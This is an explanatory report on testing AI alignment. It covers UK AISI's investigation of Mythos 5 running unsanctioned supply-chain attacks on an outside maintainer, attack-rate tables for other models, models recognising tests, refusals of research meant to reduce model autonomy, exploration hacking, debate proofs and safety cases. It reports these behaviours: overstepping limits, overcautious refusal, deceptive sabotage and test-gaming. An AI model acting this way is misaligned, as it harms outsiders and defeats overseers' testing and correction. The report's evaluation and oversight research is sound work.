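In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at UK AISI then used simulated tools to replay the incident from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. An agent on a long task works from a summary of its progress. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to that summary, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test or that the internet was real. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs.

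The researchers also stopped the task and asked Mythos 5 about the attack directly. When the summary had about four additions, it usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was outside its task. Questioning a model is much quicker than watching it work for hours, but a regulator who relied on these answers would have badly misjudged what Mythos 5 would do. The researchers suspect that its alignment training carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they could not test this because they lacked details of the training.

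Mythos 5 often justified the attack by claiming that the maintainer was simulated, and many of its reasons were poor. For example, it cited dates in 2026 as evidence that its surroundings were artificial, although the year was 2026. Every clearly invalid reason they catalogued supported continuing the attack. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", and think training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them complete the task.

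### Simulations of the same behaviour

To find out whether other models would do the same, the institute wrote 100 fictional scenarios based on the incident. Each gives the model a hard cybersecurity challenge, a list of permitted targets, a record of failed attempts and what appears to be internet access. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) ran each scenario five times in Petri, a tool in which a second AI model simulates everything the tested model interacts with. They again switched off the cyber classifiers.

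According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. These figures cover only the most severe stage of an attack and exclude runs in which a model created a fake identity but got no further, so the share of runs with any unsanctioned action was higher.

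The rate depended heavily on the instructions. On the ten scenarios that had most often triggered this behaviour in Astra in early testing, it reached the most severe stage in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added a sentence to the instructions saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, the count fell to 4 of 49. Astra also asked for permission in 82% of its runs on those ten scenarios. An automatic reply always told it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated that reply as approval.

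The 29.2% is therefore a result for one model with particular instructions and no classifiers, in scenarios that the researchers wrote to provoke this behaviour. It is not an estimate of how often Astra would attack outsiders in ordinary use. OpenAI reports the opposite ranking from its own alignment evaluations, in which Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both rankings could be right because the tests use different tasks, so a regulator would have to decide which tasks matter before judging which model is safer.

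Järviniemi and colleagues later ran the 100 scenarios on eight models, including the three from OpenAI.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

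The figures for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol are close to the earlier ones, so the evaluation gives fairly stable results, at least when the institute runs it. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model ran out of room for more text in 153 of its 200 runs.

### Tests for sabotage before release

The institute has also published an alignment evaluation of a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested it alongside Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company and had opportunities to do safety research badly on purpose. One task was to choose a monitor for another AI system, and a model could have deliberately picked a poor one. In some scenarios the research would change the tested model itself, which might give it a motive for sabotage.

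The researchers found no sabotage. An AI grader flagged some runs, but people reviewed a selection of these and found only false alarms. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help, however, especially with research meant to reduce a model's autonomy. An open refusal inconveniences the company but doesn't mislead anyone about whether the work has been done.

### How much a clean result proves

The earlier calculation for the coding model, which put its sabotage rate below 0.3% after 1,000 clean tests, works for any number of independent runs. If *n* runs produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have a 5% chance:

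(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. So 300 runs without a failure give an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, and it takes about 30,000 to lower the bound to 1 in 10,000. If the testers see a single failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and they need roughly 47,000 runs to lower it to 1 in 10,000.

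A government could afford 30,000 runs. At $85 a run, the institute's estimate for one simulated network attack by Claude Opus 4.6, they would cost about $2.6 million, or 3% of UK AISI's average annual budget. But the testers would have to repeat the runs for each new version of the model. A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 also may not be low enough, because a model that carried out a million tasks a day would still fail up to 100 times a day.

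Two models in the table, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, had clean results. The formula gives upper bounds of 1% for Opus 5.5 and 0.6% for GPT-5.5, but it assumes independent runs, and the researchers repeated the same 100 scenarios three or five times. If repeats of a scenario always turned out the same way, there would be only 100 independent results, and the bound would be 3% for both models. The right bound for each model is between the formula's figure and 3%.

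The formula also assumes that testers notice every failure. In the sabotage study, Souly, Kirk and colleagues had no confirmed case of sabotage, so they found it hard to tune their grader and could not measure how many real cases it would miss. If a grader misses half of all failures, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

GPT-5.5's clean result has a different weakness. Järviniemi and colleagues read the reasoning that the model wrote as it worked and found that it usually stopped because of practical obstacles, and less often because an attack would be harmful or out of scope. It therefore behaved well partly because it lacked the means to attack, and a more capable model might get past the same obstacles. The higher rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra fit this explanation, though OpenAI may also have changed how it trained them.

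### Scenarios nobody thought to test

A bound applies only to the kinds of task that the testers sampled. Suppose the company's coding model plants a weakness in 30% of its tasks on one type of customer system, which accounts for 1 in 1,000 of all its tasks, and behaves well on the rest. A random sample of 30,000 real tasks would include about 30 on that type of system and reveal about nine planted weaknesses. If the testers write their own scenarios and never think of that type of system, they could get 30,000 clean runs and report a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, when the true rate is 3 in 10,000.

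UK AISI's published sabotage tests checked whether models would undermine safety research, but did not cover attacks on strangers' software. The institute built an evaluation for those attacks only after the July incident. In a statement quoted by Help Net Security, it also acknowledges that finding failures not seen in earlier models remains an open technical problem. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

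Developers can rely less on invented scenarios by searching records of what models have already done. After its models broke into outside organisations' systems during cyber evaluations, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Such a search examines far more behaviour than a few hundred test runs, but it finds failures only after they have happened, and only if the reviewing model recognises them. One of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed one of the four incidents, because Mythos 5's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

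### Models that recognise tests

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better or worse than it would in real use. If it concludes that its surroundings are simulated, which researchers call simulation awareness, it may decide that nobody can get hurt and behave worse. If it concludes that the testers are checking its alignment, it may behave better, so a test that finds no bad behavior is hard to trust.

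UK AISI's two studies measured both, mostly by searching the models' written reasoning.

| Model and setting | What the researchers counted | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, sabotage scenarios | Mentioned that it might be in a test | 26.5%, or 36.3% with extended reasoning |
| Claude Opus 4.5 before release, sabotage scenarios | Mentioned that it might be in a test | 12.7%, or 17.1% with extended reasoning |
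| Claude Mythos 5, supply-chain scenarios | Considered unprompted that it might be in an alignment test | 2% |
| Claude Mythos 5, supply-chain scenarios | Identified an alignment test when asked afterwards | 45% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, supply-chain scenarios | Stated that the results from its tools were fake | 24% |
| GPT-6 Astra, supply-chain scenarios | Stated that the results from its tools were fake | 89% |

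The two figures for Mythos 5 are a reason to treat the unprompted counts with caution, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. However, the question itself may have led Mythos 5 to suspect a test.

Making simulations more realistic only partly prevents models from recognising them as tests. When Souly, Kirk and colleagues ran ordinary coding tasks through their improved version of Petri, models could barely distinguish the results from records of real work. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models did much better with the sabotage scenarios, probably because a convenient chance to undermine safety research is suspicious however realistic the details are. The researchers argue that this matters less if a real task of the same kind would arouse the same suspicion. Models can also find clues that testers left by accident. In April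 2026, UK AISI reported that an AI agent in one of its closed test environments had worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its staff.

Evaluation awareness weakens the 3/*n* bound. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well when it does. Then only 100 of 1,000 clean runs are evidence of how it behaves at other times, so the upper bound for unrecognised situations is 3% rather than the 0.3% that the formula gives for 1,000 runs. If the model recognises every test, the runs provide no bound for those situations.

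The results for Anthropic's newer models are encouraging but hard to interpret. The attack rate fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5, which may mean that Anthropic fixed the problem. But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test, and Järviniemi and colleagues decline to say whether a fix or this suspicion explains the lower rate.

### Whether results carry over to more capable models

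Geoffrey Irving, now at Resolution, thinks that even an accurate test of today's models may be little help in predicting how later ones will behave. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he argued that the evidence of good behaviour so far comes from models that are below human level in many ways. People can still understand what these models do, and so can reward the right behaviour in training. He thinks models' behaviour could change suddenly once people can no longer understand what they do.

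Engineers can read the coding model's changes today and spot a planted weakness. If a later version writes code that no engineer can follow, the company will reward code that looks right to its reviewers during training. Testers who find no weaknesses may have failed to recognise them.

Irving gives Sparrow, a model he worked on at DeepMind, as an example of training that did not carry over to a new task. The team trained it to answer factual questions without making racist statements, then trained it to write poetry. It still answered questions acceptably, but it would readily write racist poems.

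Tom Reed, the interviewer, replied that Sparrow was a weak model and a much more capable one would apply a rule against racism to poetry too. Irving accepted that models may get better at this but thought AI companies were relying too heavily on that improvement. He said Anthropic's Fable had recently refused to help with his rental contract because it misclassified the request as something like a cyberattack. He also recalled having the same disagreement in about 2018 with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, who expected good behaviour to carry over as models grew.

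Reed also raised an argument from Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind that models should not learn to try to seize power, because developers train them on tasks that last a month at most, which is too short for seizing power to pay off. Irving answered that a plan lasting years can consist of steps that each take less than a week, so a model that could complete the steps and correct its mistakes might manage the whole plan. Irving's answer shows that short training tasks would not necessarily prevent such a plan, but not that a model would attempt one.

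UK AISI's results give Irving's argument some support. Mythos 5 could explain why the attack was wrong and then carry it out, much as Sparrow, a far less capable model, followed its rule in one setting and ignored it in another. The attack rate rose from zero to 7% to 32% across three successive OpenAI models but fell among Anthropic's later models, so greater capability does not always make behaviour worse. A regulator therefore cannot assume that a finding about one model applies to its successor. The results don't test Irving's larger claim, because people could still read and judge what all of these models had done.

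### Tests as grounds for refusal

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a non-profit co-founded by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, argues that testing is crucial for finding failures but cannot show that important classes of problem are absent. RESI compares AI safety with the early days of encryption, when designers patched each code after someone broke it. Later cryptographers defined security precisely and built systems that met the definition under stated assumptions, and RESI wants to do the same for AI.

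No number of clean runs proves that a problem is absent, as RESI says, but regulators rarely require such proof. If 3,000 patients take a new medicine without a serious reaction, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000, and a regulator might reasonably approve it. The stronger reason to doubt a clean AI test is that a model's bad behaviour might disappear because the model is being tested, whereas a medicine's side effects do not disappear because the patient is in a trial.

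Tests are much better at showing that a claim of alignment is false than that it is true. If a developer claims that its model never attacks outsiders, one confirmed attack refutes the claim. If the developer claims a rate below 1 in 10,000 runs, one attack in 100 runs is strong evidence against the claim, because the chance of seeing any attack would be less than 1% if the claim were true. This holds only if the runs are a fair sample of the use the claim covers. Scenarios designed to provoke attacks can disprove "never", but they can't measure how often attacks happen in ordinary use.

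Souly and colleagues accept that Astra's knowledge that the targets were fake may explain some of its behaviour, but note that it broke its instructions either way. A model that behaves well only when it believes its targets are real can still harm people when it is mistaken. Astra sometimes misread the evidence, and dismissed one string as fake for having 63 characters when the string had the correct 64. In the incidents Anthropic investigated, the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

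A regulator could therefore refuse approval because a model failed a test, without waiting for a method that proves alignment. OpenAI may already have made a similar decision about its own product. The Italian technology site Punto Informatico reports in *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* that the company suspended the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of this kind of problem. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra with the classifiers switched on, after UK AISI tested the model.

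Refusing every model that fails would also encourage developers to train their models until they passed. A model can pass by becoming safer, but it can also pass by learning to recognise the test. Passing would become weaker evidence of safety the more a regulator relied on one set of scenarios, so the regulator would need to keep writing new ones and keep some of them secret.

When a model fails a test, the result meets the five conditions for usable evidence fairly well. It concerns a specific model, although a regulator would also want results with the classifiers on. Reviewers can confirm an attack by reading the transcript, so false alarms need not be common. Outsiders can repeat part of the work because a version of Petri is open source and the institute has published sample scenarios, but they would need the companies' permission to switch off the classifiers and read the models' full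 reasoning. A failure counts even if the model suspected it was being tested, for the reasons above.

A clean result has an unknown error rate and fails the condition on evaluation awareness. Neither study sets a threshold for passing. If a regulator set the threshold at no attacks in 300 runs, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 would both pass, one perhaps because it recognised the test and the other largely because it ran into practical obstacles.

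## Safety cases and the mathematics behind them

A clean test result would be more useful to a regulator who also had reason to expect the model to behave well in untested situations. Safety engineers combine such reasons with test results in a safety case. Researchers at UK AISI have sketched a safety case for alignment, and it is the closest publicly funded work to what a company might one day submit to a regulator.

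### How a safety case works

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Operators of offshore oil and gas installations now have to produce them too. A company in these industries has to explain why its system is safe in its particular setting, because following a list of rules is not enough.

The company with the coding model could set out its case like this:

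1. The claim is that the model will not cause serious harm through weaknesses in the company's billing software.
2. The argument breaks that claim into two smaller ones: the model plants weaknesses in fewer than 1 in 10,000 changes, and a second AI model catches 99% of them before they reach customers.
3. The evidence is a set of test results for each of the smaller claims.
4. The stated assumptions are that the model works only on the billing software, makes 10,000 changes a year and has no other way to cause serious harm.

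If all of this holds, fewer than one weakness a century would reach customers. An engineer who doubts the conclusion can point to the step that fails. She might object that a model attempting sabotage would plant only weaknesses that the second model tends to miss, so the 99% figure would not apply. The company would then have to find better evidence or withdraw the claim.

### UK AISI's plan to find the gaps and fund the answers

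The institute started a Safety Case Team shortly after Geoffrey Irving arrived in April 2024. It later split the team into several because different risks turned out to need different work, Irving explains in *Reflections on AISI*. Developers already had safeguards against misuse, so the institute could try to break them. When the institute began studying the risk of a model escaping its developer's control, no developer had any protection against it, so the institute's researchers built mock defences and attacked those. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitoring of this kind. Irving calls alignment "subtler still".

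In May 2025 UK AISI's alignment team published a three-step plan: write a safety case for a promising alignment method as if the research had succeeded, identify the missing evidence, and pay specialists to produce it. The team thought that alignment researchers too often chose problems because they were elegant or easy to make progress on, and neglected more important ones. Sketching a safety case would show which problems its argument depended on, and would turn some of them into questions that mathematicians could answer without first becoming experts on AI safety. The team estimated that ten times as many theorists could work on alignment without running out of existing problems.

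The Alignment Project, which opened that July, offered the money. Its website lists ten open problems on one method, debate, and describes every existing version of it as inadequate in some way (UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*).

The team began with honesty, because a misaligned system would usually have to deceive people to do great harm. If the coding model were reliably honest, the company could ask it whether a change contained a weakness. Honesty is also easier to define than alignment, and people can sometimes check it. But UK AISI accepts that honesty is not enough, since an honest system can still be wrong.

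### Debate and the arguments nobody can refute

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems on work that people cannot check unaided. Two systems argue about whether an answer is right, a person picks the winner, and training rewards the winner.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that would suit the coding model. One debater, the coder, submits a large code change, and the other, the critic, looks for faults. The critic claims that a function returns the wrong value. The coder traces the function line by line to show that the value is right. The critic disputes one line, which relies on a software library, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the company runs a different version of the library. An engineer can look up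 the version and settle the dispute without reading the change.

The engineer checks only one fact out of thousands, the one on which the two debaters ended up disagreeing. If an honest critic can always steer the debate to the flaw in a dishonest argument, lying is a losing strategy. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that this arrangement would let a judge who can make only quick checks settle any question that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computer would take.

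Their proof assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, which real systems do not have. Without it, a dishonest debater can make an argument with a flaw that neither side can find. Beth Barnes described this problem, known as the obfuscated arguments problem, in 2020, after it had appeared in experiments with human debaters.

Suppose the question is whether a 600-digit number is prime, and the number is the product of two 300-digit primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime but does not reveal its factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them. The dishonest debater insists that the number is prime. It divides all the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can only guess which. Whichever range it picks, the dishonest debater divides that range into ten smaller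 ones and repeats the claim. There are roughly 10^300 candidates for the smaller factor, so the honest debater has about one chance in 10^300 of finding it by guessing. The judge almost certainly sees a number that is not a factor, and rules for the dishonest debater.

A coding model could win in the same way with a program that fails somewhere neither debater can locate.

### Prover-estimator debate

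Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a version of debate in which the honest side does not have to find the flaw. A prover, Alice, splits her claim into subclaims. An estimator, Bob, gives the probability that each subclaim is true. Alice then chooses a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. If she is right about the direction, she receives a reward in proportion to Bob's error, and if she is wrong, she receives a penalty. They then debate that subclaim in the same way, continuing until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge.

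Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob estimates that exactly one is false, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice can do no better than choose one at random, and she will probably choose a true one. Bob's error is then only 10 percentage points, and her reward is small. If she hides a flaw in the same way in the next round, his error shrinks to about one point. Alice therefore gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw, even though Bob never finds it.

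An honest Alice can also lose under these rules, because Bob can defeat a correct argument by casting a little doubt on many of its parts. To win, she needs an argument that still holds if a few of its parts are wrong. Suppose she claims that most of 99 studies support a drug, and 66 of them do. Her claim stays true unless at least 17 of the 66 turn out to be wrong. A 99-step mathematical proof, by contrast, fails if any step is wrong.

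Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number, *ρ*. If each subclaim has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most *ρε*. The value of *ρ* is 66/17, or about 4, for the drug and 99 for the proof. An argument with a low *ρ* is stable. If Alice has only unstable arguments for a true claim, Bob wins and the system rejects the claim, which is safe but unhelpful.

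Instability could be a serious limitation for the coding model. If Alice argues that a change is safe because each of its 99 functions is safe, one bad function makes her conclusion false, just as one bad step ruins a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that she could instead offer many overlapping tests, so that her conclusion does not depend on any single one. They also suggest using proof-checking software for the mathematical steps, the approach ARIA funds. It is less clear that overlapping tests would reveal a weakness that a capable model had designed to pass them.

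The main theorem applies when Alice can answer every subclaim herself and has a stable argument for nearly every question. Training must also bring the two debaters close to an equilibrium, where Alice cannot do much better given that Bob will respond as well as he can. Under these conditions, Alice answers all but a small fraction of questions correctly.

The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists but gives developers no practical way to produce him. The procedure that constructs him requires the right answers in advance, and finding those could take an impossible amount of computing. The upper limit on his size grows roughly eightfold with each extra subclaim per round, so ten subclaims multiply it by more than a billion. Real training might find a much smaller Bob, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

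### Progress since 2025

In a revision dated July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues disclose that an earlier version of their theorem contained an error, which came from how they had defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, university researchers who are now co-authors, found and fixed it. They did so without access to any company's model, which is an advantage of mathematical evidence. But a safety case that cited the earlier version would have relied on a faulty proof.

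The same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind published a better protocol in October 2026, in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states which are true. Bob calculates how easily a few errors could overturn her conclusion. If the conclusion is too fragile, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter most to the conclusion, and the debate continues on that one.

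In the drug example, if most of the studies do not support the drug, at least 17 of the 66 that Alice cites must be false, so Bob has about a one in four chance of picking a false one. Suppose each study depends on 99 further claims with the same structure, and each of those on 99 more. After three rounds, Bob has at least about a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false claim that a person can check. About 300 such debates would catch the lie 99% of the time, whereas checking everything would take almost a million human judgements.

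This result is stronger than the earlier one in two ways. The 2025 theorem covered Alice's answers on average across many questions, while the new one covers each question separately. In the earlier protocol, Bob's winning strategy could also depend in a complicated way on what Alice did, but now he can follow one fixed procedure whatever she does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training easier and more stable.

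They also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box, meaning it can put questions to people but cannot examine how they reach their answers. All debate theory so far has treated judgement this way, so fragile arguments will continue to take a lot of work to check unless somebody finds a different kind of protocol.

Even a correct verdict may not make a debate safe. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, studies a debater that wins with accurate claims but chooses and phrases them to influence the judge about something else. The paper shows that small biases in these choices need not affect who wins, but the information they convey can add up over many rounds. For example, a coding model could honestly defend a harmless change while steering engineers towards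 a software library it prefers. Holland and colleagues propose checking for biases that persist across rounds, which limits the opportunity for such steering but does not remove it.

Other theorists released two more papers on debate in 2026, *Debate is efficient with your time* and *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. Canada's research council supported the second, and ARIA and Coefficient Giving fund one of its authors, Vinayak Pathak.

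Experimental support for debate lags behind the theory. In several studies, debate helped people or weaker models judge more accurately, but mainly when the debaters had information the judge lacked, such as a text the judge had not read. Debate has not reliably helped when the judge had the same information but was less capable than the debaters, which is the case that matters most for supervising advanced AI.

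### The 2025 debate sketch

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) was the institute's first detailed sketch of a safety case for alignment. It describes a hypothetical AI company that uses a slightly superhuman agent to do AI research. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. A second copy of the system advises staff but cannot run code.

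The main danger Buhl and colleagues consider is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by faking results. Their top claim is that the agent will not cause unacceptable outcomes, even though it might be capable of doing so. An inability argument could not support this claim, because it works only for a model that lacks the capability. They support it with four other claims.

| Supporting claim | Evidence it needs | What is missing |
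|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well | A proof that efficient players exist; signs that training has levelled off; evidence that the agent did not hold back | A reliable way to tell whether the agent held back |
| An agent that plays well gives correct answers, apart from a small share of errors | A proof that debate gives the same answers as a far more thorough process; trials of human judges; evidence that real arguments are stable | Evidence of stability; good enough human judgement |
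| The error rate stays low when the company uses the agent | Continued training on the agent's real work, set up correctly | A method for uses in which a single error could do great harm |
| Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm | An estimate of how many bad actions sabotage would take, and of how many the agent could get away with | A tested estimate for a real system |

The largest gap is in the support for the first claim. A model might avoid certain strategies in training so that training cannot reinforce them, which researchers call exploration hacking. For example, a debater might never use a strong counterargument, to keep people from learning of it. Its scores would level off, and the developers would wrongly conclude that it was playing as well as it could. One proposed check is to keep training one debater while holding the other fixed. If the fixed debater's reward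 hardly drops, the debater still in training has probably not found a strong strategy it had been ignoring. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to make such checks reliable. They also say their belief that exploration hacking is the main obstacle is mostly a hunch, and they leave the box for that evidence empty.

The second claim is hard to support because people can't confirm the agent's answers by checking them, or they would not need debate. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare debate with an imaginary process that works through every possible argument and counterargument and has people judge each one. The company would have to show that debate reaches the same answers as this process, and that the process reaches the truth. The work on prover-estimator debate and its successor addresses the first requirement.

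The second part depends on human judges. Their random mistakes tend to cancel out over a long training run, but shared biases do not, and a debater could learn to exploit those biases. Developers could test judges on mathematics, where the right answers are known, though people who judge proofs well may still misjudge research plans. Some true claims are hard to argue for step by step, such as an experienced scientist's judgment that an experiment is worth running. A debater might also use a word in different senses in two subclaims, so that each looks true to a judge who sees only that one. The box for evidence that arguments are stable is empty too.

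Buhl and colleagues conclude that current techniques are not enough to make a strong argument for alignment. They present the sketch as a guide to research, and much of the institute's alignment agenda developed from it.

### Asymptotic guarantees

The sketch relies on an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training process reaches a stated property if it has enough data, time and other resources. UK AISI chose this kind of proof as a compromise. It thinks tests of today's models may be too weak to justify trust in much more capable ones, and a complete proof about a real AI system may be too hard.

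A guarantee of this kind normally leaves a small error rate. Suppose the theorem shows that a model answers at most 1 question in 10,000 wrongly. Over a million questions, the model can make up to 100 errors. Suppose one of them is critical, such as whether a code change is safe to install in a power station. If the errors fall at random, the chance that the model gets that question wrong is at most 0.01%. If the model can choose where to err, the chance can be as high as 100%, because it can get that question and up to 99 others wrong without exceeding the guaranteed rate.

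Averages of this kind are good enough when no single error matters much. If the coding model writes a clumsy error message, an engineer can fix it and the company can retrain the model. Buhl and colleagues restrict their sketch to such low-stakes uses and assume that every error the agent makes is as harmful as it could be.

Buhl and colleagues then count errors. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a 12-hour run and gets 1 in 1,000 wrong, and that effective sabotage would take 30 bad actions. The agent then averages ten errors per run, and if the errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more in one run is about 1 in 4 million. However, an agent could make no errors for 99 runs and 1,000 in the hundredth and still have the same average. The company tries to prevent this by debating every action, retraining the agent at regular intervals and resetting the data centre between runs.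 Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the resets, or that separate runs might coordinate without communicating because they come from the same model.

For high-stakes uses, they offer only early ideas. The company could have the agent propose many candidate actions and debate them before carrying any out. Li and colleagues' protocol also helps in theory, because an honest Bob can expose a lie on any question, including the critical one. But a company would have to train its Bob, and a trained Bob might fail on the questions where his failure would help Alice most.

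An asymptotic guarantee may also establish a low error rate after enough training without specifying whether "enough" means a month or a thousand years. A regulator assessing a finished model would need to know whether that model's training had gone far enough.

### The critique from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues, who work at a publicly funded training centre in York, think AI researchers have borrowed the safety case without enough of the practice behind it. In established industries, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design, and revise it until the system goes out of service. AI safety cases mostly address whether to release a model that already exists. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that test flights are just one part of the case for it.

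An engineer of this school would ask the coding company how it had tried to prevent sabotage at every stage. The engineer would want to know what the company rewarded during training, whether anyone considered that this might encourage deception, who monitors the model now, and who can switch it off. A safety case based only on tests of the finished model would not include this information.

Feakins and colleagues also criticise much of the literature for considering too narrow a range of harms. One influential framework counts only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. A model that flatters vulnerable users could cause psychological harm without approaching that level. They also find mistakes in technique. In the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues, for instance, one claim rests directly on evidence, with no argument explaining why that evidence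 is sufficient.

Their remedy is to build the safety case on a continuing assessment of risk:

1. The company identifies the hazards that its system could create over its whole life.
2. It removes each hazard if it can, and otherwise makes the harm less likely or less severe.
3. It records every hazard in a log, with the action taken and the risk that remains.
4. A named person decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more to reduce it. British practice is to keep reducing a risk until the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.
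5. The safety case explains why all of this makes the system acceptably safe, and the company updates it as things change.

The example given for step 4 is a result from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception. A training method cut the rate of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. Under the York proposal, a named person would have to accept responsibility for the remaining risk.

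Defenders of the sketches can fairly reply that Buhl and colleagues wrote theirs to discover which research was missing, not as grounds for approving a system. Their sketch is also less open to the main criticism than most AI safety cases, because its central evidence concerns how the company trains the agent, and it requires training to continue for as long as the agent is in use. Most importantly, better procedures do not supply the missing science. Aircraft engineers understand why a wing holds, so they can trace a hazard to a part and strengthen that part. Nobody can yet trace deception in this way, and listing it in a hazard log would not show whether the company's controls worked. Feakins and colleagues themselves take the evidence for their worked example from existing AI safety research, and they expect many of the quantitative methods used in safety engineering to be difficult to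 apply to AI.

That reply defends the sketches as research, but it would not help a company that submitted one to a regulator. The debate sketch lists three ways the agent could cause harm (sabotaged research, malicious code and escape from the data centre) but analyses only the first. It leaves the copy of the agent that advises staff to a separate argument. A company that kept a hazard log would at least have to show how it had dealt with the other dangers. The two approaches mostly address different gaps, so a regulator would have reason to ask for both.

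### Proofs about real neural networks

Several of the people behind the institute's plan now pursue it at Resolution, where they are more open about the limits of the mathematics. Asymptotic guarantees exist for some simple learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution does not aim to prove any for neural networks. It plans to prove theorems that make assumptions about training, and then to make real training match those assumptions as closely as it can, accepting that they may not strictly hold.

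Engineers often rely on idealized mathematics. They can use a formula for an ideal beam to design a bridge because they have measured how far real beams depart from the ideal, and they add a safety margin to match. Nobody has yet made the equivalent measurements for debate as a training method. A regulator would need some idea of how quickly the guaranteed error rate worsens as training departs from the theorem's assumptions, and the theorem alone cannot provide that.

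Resolution hopes other fields will help close the gap. Learning theory might show which of a game's equilibria a neural network will reach in practice. Resolution considers debate useless if safe equilibria exist but training never reaches them. Learning theory might also show when in training a developer can best influence a model's behaviour, while debate could be used to judge which behaviour to reward. Resolution does not think any one of its approaches is highly likely to succeed alone, so it is pursuing several at once.

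It also predicts that AI systems will do much of this research. It argues that theory makes this automation safer because proofs give researchers a way besides experiments to filter out false progress, and it claims that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". But it cites and agrees with a warning by Bowkis and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, that AI systems will make some mistakes that are very hard to catch in work that depends on a researcher's judgement, even if the systems aren't trying to deceive anyone.

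The faulty stability theorem shows how this could happen. The trouble began with a definition, and Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. As with ARIA's proofs, people would have to check the definitions themselves, and they would have little time for each if AI systems produced hundreds of theorems a week. The problem also affects the debate sketch, which is about an agent that does AI research. A company might use that agent to help align its successor, and an honest mistake could then pass into the next safety case.

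### What a finished case would offer a regulator

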